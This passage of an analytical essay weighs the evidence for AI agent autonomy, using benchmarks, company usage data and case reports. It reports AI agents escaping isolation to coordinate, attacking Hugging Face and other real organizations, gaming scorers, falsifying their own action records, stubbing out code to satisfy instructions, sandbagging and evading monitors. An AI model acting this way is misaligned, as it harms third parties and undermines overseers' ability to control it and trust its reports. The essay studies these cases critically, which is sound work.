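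How much autonomy a model can handle also depends on how often the user can accept failure. The Decoder reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about four minutes of running time at the same assumed speed. A user who wanted an 80% success rate would therefore have good reason to check much sooner than 42 minutes.

The overhang may well exist for people who approve every action without reading it. To measure it, Anthropic could remove the approval step from randomly chosen low-risk sessions and compare the finished work. The usage records alone can't show what would have happened if people had let Claude continue.

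### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's records are closer to a test of autonomous capability because they include an estimate of whether each task succeeded. In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI describes using an automated "agentic classifier" to sort researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and assesses success when it can determine the outcome. OpenAI leaves out uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

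Leaving out uncertain cases can skew the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, this method would give a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The update that OpenAI published on 18 November estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
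|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. The figures for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
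| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is larger than the total improvement since March. Monitoring a training run can take a person hours, but much of that time may go to repeating the same checks. Code for running a model has to work with a large existing system, and an early mistake can break everything built on it. The 79% for monitoring is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the same score on the coding tasks would be.

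Work that an agent completes alone may still need fixing afterwards. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. OpenAI's September report found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. But some of those agents might have succeeded anyway, because a researcher may step in only to save time or change a preference.

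OpenAI's researchers now run so many agents that they can't watch each one closely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day in October. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours a day would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. This is good evidence that OpenAI allows its agents a lot of autonomy, but the hours include work that failed.

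People still supply most of the direction. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output. That measure counts tokens, though, and a page of planning can determine what goes into thousands of lines of code.

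### When researchers delegate different work

OpenAI warned that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate, Infobae reports. The effect can be large. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing code for running models. Only the 79% and 25% in this example are OpenAI's figures.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, as a share of all tasks | 20% | 40% |
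| Success at monitoring | 60% | 79% |
| Success at writing the code | 15% | 25% |
| Overall success | 24% | 47% |

The overall rate nearly doubled. If monitoring had remained at 20% of tasks, the October rate would have been 36%, so about half of the rise came from the change in the mix of tasks.

Some evidence suggests a shift in this direction. In September, OpenAI reported especially notable growth in agent use for technical help and monitoring, which resemble the two categories with the highest success rates in November. But it also said researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the average success rate. OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating every month's success rate with the same mix of work.

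A fixed mix wouldn't remove every such change. Researchers also learn which coding jobs an agent is likely to finish and how to describe them clearly. Better instructions make the agent more useful, but they don't mean the model has become more capable.

### The gap between benchmarks and company data

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company data show far less capability than METR's time horizons suggest. He puts the 80% horizon for internal research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's, but for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or roughly nine and six hours.

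Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He says these adjustments don't change his overall conclusions much. He doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Google, so the difference between 16 and 9 minutes is poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are better.

Some of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times newcomers to a project, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Naam says METR and the forecasters who use its data knew this. If the company estimates assume such a specialist, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four.

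An agent inside a company may also have much less context than the person it replaces. Unlike METR's self-contained instructions, a researcher's request may omit what a colleague would already know, such as why an earlier version failed. A failure caused by missing information still matters when deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence about what the agent could do with a proper briefing.

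The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also partly extrapolations, because he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, although Mythos Preview predates the models in use in October.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more, as a rough calculation can show. The calculation fits a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the time bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

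| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each curve has only two points, so these figures are very uncertain, particularly the 80% horizons, which depend on extending the curve to much shorter tasks. But the same data can give very different impressions. The 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can also succeed on almost half of tasks that take two to four hours.

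The gap from METR's results is also smaller at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is roughly five times the October estimate, and a difference in how fast the people work could explain all of that gap. There might still be a gap for the stronger models that OpenAI's staff use, but METR's task suite can't measure their horizons reliably.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. This slower growth is hard to interpret because agents could have improved while researchers gave them harder jobs. A benchmark is better for measuring growth in ability because its tasks stay largely the same. Naam is right to give more weight to the company data when predicting how often an agent will finish a research task inside a company without help.

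### Assistance and autonomous work at Anthropic

Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The 26% covers work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure.

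The share of work that Claude leads can rise without Claude taking over any work from people. Suppose staff do 100 units of work, and Claude then leads another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share would be 26%, although staff would still be doing the same 100 units. The extra work could be valuable, but it wouldn't show that Claude could do the original 100.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Todd says this agrees with other methods. But the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over, and an AI that can lead a project under supervision may still need a supervisor.

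METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's contribution at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

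This finding is about speed, and a team can work much faster even when its agents need constant direction. Staff told METR that the acceleration came "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions". METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

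Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimate that they are, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

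Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but requires other assumptions. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions or conclusion. The estimate also includes code that people planned, corrected and approved, so it doesn't measure how much the agents did without human help.

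Outsiders can't check METR's assessment properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. Anthropic's own public account is not an adequate substitute, because METR thinks the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

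METR saw internal documents on autonomous research contributions. These could show which tasks Claude completed without help, how often it failed and who noticed the mistakes. For now, the public has little more than METR's summary of what staff told it.

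## Case reports of large projects and unauthorized actions

Usage records combine thousands of jobs, so they don't show how an agent carried out any particular one. A case report follows a single project or incident closely enough to show who made which decisions. It can establish that an agent did something at least once under the conditions described, which is sometimes enough to refute a claim that agents can't do it.

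A single case report gives little idea of how often the same thing would happen again. Even if agents succeeded at a large project only 5% of the time, a company that tried it once would have a one in twenty chance of seeing a success. A single case is also poor evidence of cause, because all its conditions occurred together. Finding out which ones mattered requires changing one and running the agents again.

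### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner is not a neutral observer, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

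The original code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Up to 64 agents worked at once, in about 50 workflows that Sumner set up and monitored. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner made the main decisions before the agents translated anything. He chose to convert everything at once and keep the old structure, so that the Rust code would closely match the Zig code. He spent about three hours talking to Claude to produce a translation guide, had agents work out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, and read the results himself. He then tried the procedure on three files. He also had a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they worked on the new version.

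In each workflow, one agent made a change, at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another then applied the corrections. After the first translation, the agents worked through about 16,000 compilation errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed.

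He also had to correct the process several times.

| What the agents did | What Sumner changed |
|---|---|
| Working in one shared copy of the code, they ran commands that hid or discarded each other's changes. | He had the workflow forbid those commands, and divided the agents among four copies. |
| Told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stand-ins. | He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. |
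| They ran tests that exhausted the machine's resources. | He limited the memory and processing power that tests could use, though the machine still crashed several times. |

The stand-ins are the most worrying of these because they let the agents meet the instruction without doing the work. The agents might have dealt with them later, when tests failed, but Sumner intervened first.

The agents wrote 690 million tokens, and the merged code added about a million lines. At ten tokens per line, that code is about 1.5% of what they wrote. Most of the rest was presumably reasoning, reviews and code they later replaced, so the project depended heavily on checking and redoing work.

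The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one of them, an agent had given part of a list of filenames a temporary size, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. The agent had planned for that step, but it was overlooked among the thousands of changes that followed. As a result, the limit fell from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and real projects reached it.

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. The software developer Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Bun's developers had still released the new version only as a preview, but it was already on a very large number of computers as part of Claude Code. This widespread use is much better evidence of the new version's quality than the test results alone.

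Much of the port consisted of translating files one by one, which METR would count as many short tasks, so it doesn't show that the agents have a time horizon of three working years. The errors and failing tests were more interconnected, but the agents could still check their work against the old program's correct output. The case shows that agents can finish a very large job when a skilled person has designed the process and a program can check most of the result.

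### A compiler and a shop

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for three families of processor.

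Carlini didn't intervene while the agents worked, but he had built the tests, environment and feedback that allowed them to continue without him. When they first tried to compile Linux, all sixteen ran into the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs, so adding agents brought little benefit. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files and the agents' compiler the rest, so different agents could find different faults.

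InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports that the compiler also built many other open-source projects. Carlini could not fix some of its limitations, including its lack of a 16-bit compiler, which Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, later reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important. Compilers are among the best documented kinds of software, so the project is stronger evidence of sustained work than of invention.

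In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, a task with no automated tests to check its work. People gave it a starting balance, an instruction to make a profit, and tools for searching the web, keeping notes, setting prices and messaging customers. Staff at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. The agent also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

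Anthropic later reported that the shop mostly stopped losing money after the company gave the agent newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a procedure that required it to check prices before quoting them. A second agent, added as a manager to impose discipline, approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. Because Anthropic changed the model and the harness together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

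No single sale was difficult, but the agent had to keep many small decisions consistent with one goal while customers tried to talk it out of that goal, and it had no automated check to flag bad decisions. The comparison with Bun is not a fair test of how much such a check matters, since the model that ran the first shop was more than a year older than the one used on Bun. But it does suggest that Sumner's test suite did much to keep his agents on track.

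### The attack on Hugging Face

In several security tests in 2026, agents pursued long tasks that nobody had given them. The largest case began in early July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

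*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered how to leave messages for each other through a shared service for installing software. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

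According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Several features of the environment made this possible. The shared service was connected to the internet, some agents had enough budget to run for days, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. OpenAI was also not running its software for monitoring chains of thought on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

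### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main message board had little budget left. When a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, the first one passed on its notes. The successor set up several lines of research into how to fool the benchmark's scorer and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

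The agents developed rules for holding back, vetoing a plan and marking who was responsible for a shared file. One agent found that a file had disappeared and that the file's owner wasn't responding. It tested its own copy, looked at how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. This is good evidence that the agent considered how its actions would affect others.

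The rules often failed, though. One agent announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. The group also made a confident but wrong prediction about when their virtual computers would reset.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group's size alone could explain part of this. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a useful weakness, the chance of at least one finding it would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The message board then let all the others use it. The attack is therefore much better evidence of what a large group can do than of what one agent can.

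### What the agents were after

Agents could not complete many of the tasks in ExploitGym as instructed. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with impossible tasks may have found the board more often partly because they ran longer, but the difference is large enough to suggest that being stuck was a major cause.

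Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. Most were labeled as trying to learn how the scorer worked, though an agent could be assigned more than one motive.

| Motive found in the reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
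| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. Agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol misled them. The finding about the scorer is fairly secure because it also fits the messages and the long projects on the board, but the smaller numbers in the table are less secure.

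The agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct flags. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to disguise where their flags came from. OpenAI's version did not check this, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Some agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the trajectories the investigators examined contained small tests of this.

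The agents were remarkably persistent and kept to one goal across many handovers. But they didn't plan well around the most important uncertainty. They tried to find out how the scorer worked, and some arranged to send information back after their runs ended, yet the group never gave up its false belief. Many agents also had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and only hoped to find something useful.

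### Chasing a score or choosing new goals

OpenAI says the actions stemmed from attempts to complete the evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A reader commenting on a post from Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, similarly suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. On this view, the agents had no goals of their own beyond the score they were assigned, and the fault lay largely with a test that had impossible tasks and weak boundaries.

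Most of the evidence fits this. Nobody had assigned the subgoals of gaining access and credentials, but they served the aim of passing the test. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced this behavior. This resembles the reward hacking seen in earlier systems, but on a much larger scale.

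Self-interest doesn't fully explain why agents helped each other. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the group. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and one with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to.

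OpenAI describes this as agents adopting goals from one another. It had trained models to work together on some tasks and thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of that training. In one case, an agent paused because its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. The new goal came from another agent, not the user, but there is no good evidence that the agents independently developed a lasting final goal.

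The boundaries were clear enough for the agents to understand. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and a few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical. We won't." Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Pursuit of the score explains what the agents were working toward, but they also had a strong tendency to continue past limits they had recognized, especially when others were doing the same.

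### Tests on the open internet

Limits were much less clear in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later that month. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to see what they can do at their most capable, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report, which Willison quotes, says that the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knows of no resulting harm.

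Out-Law reports that AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards and the fact that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". A test that doesn't state limits is weaker evidence that an agent ignores them. However, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated how severe the activity would be and also saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours", which a missing rule about internet use would not by itself explain.

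The AISI case is unusual because the total number of runs is known. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. The 95% interval would be roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent and alike, but they weren't alike, since they involved several models and, according to the technical report, two different challenges. The numbers also don't establish that Mythos 5 is more prone to these actions than Sol, because a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each model. If Mythos 5 had made 90% of the runs, for example, it would be expected to account for about 17 of the 19 actions even if both models were equally prone to them.

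On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches show that the agents could break into systems that were not built as tests. What they show about the agents' behaviour depends on what the agents believed. An agent that mistook a real company for part of the exercise may have been following its instructions, while one that realized the company was real and continued would be more like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

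### What agents can do and what they tend to do

After the July attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions given to the public version. Case reports need this kind of experiment because it changes the model's surroundings while keeping the model the same.

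The result concerns the model's tendency to behave this way. Nothing suggests that a different harness and prompt remove its skill at breaking into systems, although they may give it fewer chances to use it. Measurements of the production version alone might therefore badly underestimate what the model could do elsewhere, and judging from the July attack alone would overestimate how often its users should expect such behaviour. Similarly, AISI's unsuccessful attempts are evidence that agents were willing to act, but not that they lacked the ability to succeed.

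OpenAI's experiment also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which mattered more. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced such behaviour, and whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning, but these questions were outside the scope of their investigation, and they could not run the research model themselves. Repeated runs in a simulated network, changing one condition at a time, would be a safer way to answer these questions.

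Even if safeguards make attacks by agents a hundred times rarer, that may not be enough when companies run very large numbers of agents. If one agent in ten attacked its surroundings in a bare test environment and one in a thousand did so with production safeguards, about 20 agents in a production batch of 20,000 would still attack. If the agents shared a message board, one attacker could be enough to give the others a way in.

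## The argument from observed behaviour to autonomy

Suppose a company has seen an agent finish many tasks and wants to know whether it could hand over a complex new one and leave the agent to it. If the company says yes because of the agent's record, it is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The agent succeeds on the tasks in the test.
2. It succeeds because it has a general ability, such as planning.
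3. The real task resembles the test tasks in the ways that matter.
4. The agent succeeds often enough for people to leave it unsupervised.
5. It keeps to the goal for the whole task.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe "agentic capabilities" as the ability to plan, use tools and work autonomously toward goals over extended periods. These abilities are easy to conflate, but an agent can use tools very well without planning or working autonomously over extended periods.

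| Premise | Evidence that bears on it most | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the test | Checked plans and proofs, scores on games and timed tasks, expert grades | The agent tricked the scorer, or a person helped |
| General ability | Reworded puzzles, unsolved problems, changes to an agent's plan, measurements inside the model | The agent knew a routine that fits only this kind of task |
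| Resemblance | Expert grades, records of everyday use | The test had a clearer goal or a better brief than the real task |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, projects that publish their failures | Somebody was watching and correcting mistakes |
| Keeping to the goal | Long simulated tasks, logs of large projects | The agent finished something easier than what the user wanted |

Someone who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only a 59% chance. But strong evidence for one premise can sometimes make up for weak evidence for another. For example, if the company only wants the agent to fix more bugs in the same program, the new tasks are so similar to the old ones that it hardly matters whether the agent's ability is general.

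### What a success or a failure shows

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence despite knowing the grammar, and a tourist may recite a phrase perfectly without knowing the language. An agent's score is also a performance, so it can understate or overstate the agent's competence.

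An agent's success at a task shows that it can do at least that much under those conditions, unless it cheated, had access to leaked answers or got human help. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. These runs show some skill at getting around a test, but not that Sol could have done the tasks properly.

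Human help can be harder to spot. According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out, and pretended to be blind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which GPT-4 couldn't do. The lie may still have been GPT-4's own idea, but the prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher hinted at it.

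Failures are harder to interpret. If an agent fails a task in all ten independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 26%, but only with the prompt, budget and tools used in the test.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organization checked GPT-5 for this. METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

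In one experiment in METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), models worked on a problem in one science while trying to convince an automated monitor that the problem was in another. They nearly always stated their plan for evading the monitor prominently in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning was a sensible check at the time. The check is less dependable for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning text is a poorer guide to what it is doing.

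The weight given to a failure, like that given to suspected cheating, should depend on how the result will be used. If an agent fails after little elicitation, that is a good reason not to rely on it yet, but only weak evidence that it is safe.

### From test tasks to other work

Newer models succeed on disguised puzzles, so retrieval alone is unlikely to explain their scores, but their abilities may still be fairly narrow. Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning models have improved most on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. They also warn that developers sometimes optimize models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

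Benchmarks need checkable answers too, so they tend to test models on the kind of work that training has improved most. An agent's ability could therefore be general across mathematics, games and well-specified programming but much weaker in work whose results are hard to check.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses, and less from the models themselves. Such gains may not carry over to fields where those tools don't work.

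The tests also leave out several features of ordinary work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones: none involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes. The last difference matters a great deal for an agent that works by trial and error, because it can try another command if one fails in a test environment, but it can't take back an angry email to a customer.

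Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The gap between benchmarks and company records confirms that real work is harder for agents, but success rates in those records have also been rising. METR's results are therefore some evidence of the direction of change, though a poor guide to how much of a particular job an agent could take over.

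### Reliability and supervision

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, and Marcus points out that even Claude Mythos Preview would fail many of METR's tasks if the standard were 80% or 95%.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that knowing what AI can do isn't enough to predict how reliably it will do it or how soon organizations will let it. They expect adoption to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because people will want evidence of safety first. On this view, even a very capable agent may work under supervision for years.

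Their argument is convincing for jobs such as accountancy or medicine, where one bad error can outweigh many successes. It is less reassuring where failed attempts have few consequences. An agent that solves an open mathematical problem once in 50 tries is useful if a program can check the proof, and one that breaks into a computer once in 50 tries is dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only taking a test, so the attack happened without anyone deciding that they were ready for deployment.

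Figures from supervised agents are hard to use as evidence about unsupervised ones. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale on which AL4, or "leads", means Claude can do most of a task from start to finish with human oversight. At AL5 Claude would work fully autonomously, but Anthropic says it has not reached this level in any area the company measured.

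Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000. If blocks were independent, a run of 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one block. Some blocked actions were probably harmless, while others might have ruined the task or caused damage. Anthropic could find out which by replaying a sample of them in an isolated copy of the system.

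An agent must keep to the user's goal as well as be reliable. One that produces a comma-separated file every time a user asks for an Excel file is consistent but does the wrong task. Automatically scored tests will miss this error if the scorer accepts the substitute, so someone has to compare the result with the original request. This comparison is hardest on long tasks, where goals can legitimately change and the user may not remember agreeing to each change.

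### When a model recognizes a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't. *Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured this ability by giving models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better. METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but didn't say in its summary how often this occurred.

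Summerfield and colleagues think the term "evaluation awareness" is too strong. An image classifier can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model that can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use may not apply that distinction to its own situation. METR's observation is more relevant because Sol was reasoning about the environment it was working in.

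A model could learn to act more carefully whenever a task contains typical signs of a test, and this alone would distort the results, whether or not the model is aware of anything. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1% of the tests it recognizes and in 10% of all other cases. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will break the rule in 2.8% of test runs, although the rate in real use will be 10%.

A test can also overstate how often a model would take risks when it knows that real people are involved. The model may take risks because it thinks nothing is real, which is one possible explanation for the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. Comparing results from the same task with and without the signs of a test would give better evidence.

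If a model recognises that it is being tested, this mostly affects measurements of what it tends to do. It lowers measurements of ability only if the model deliberately underperforms, and it can raise them if the model looks for weaknesses in the scorer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

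### The comparison with ape language

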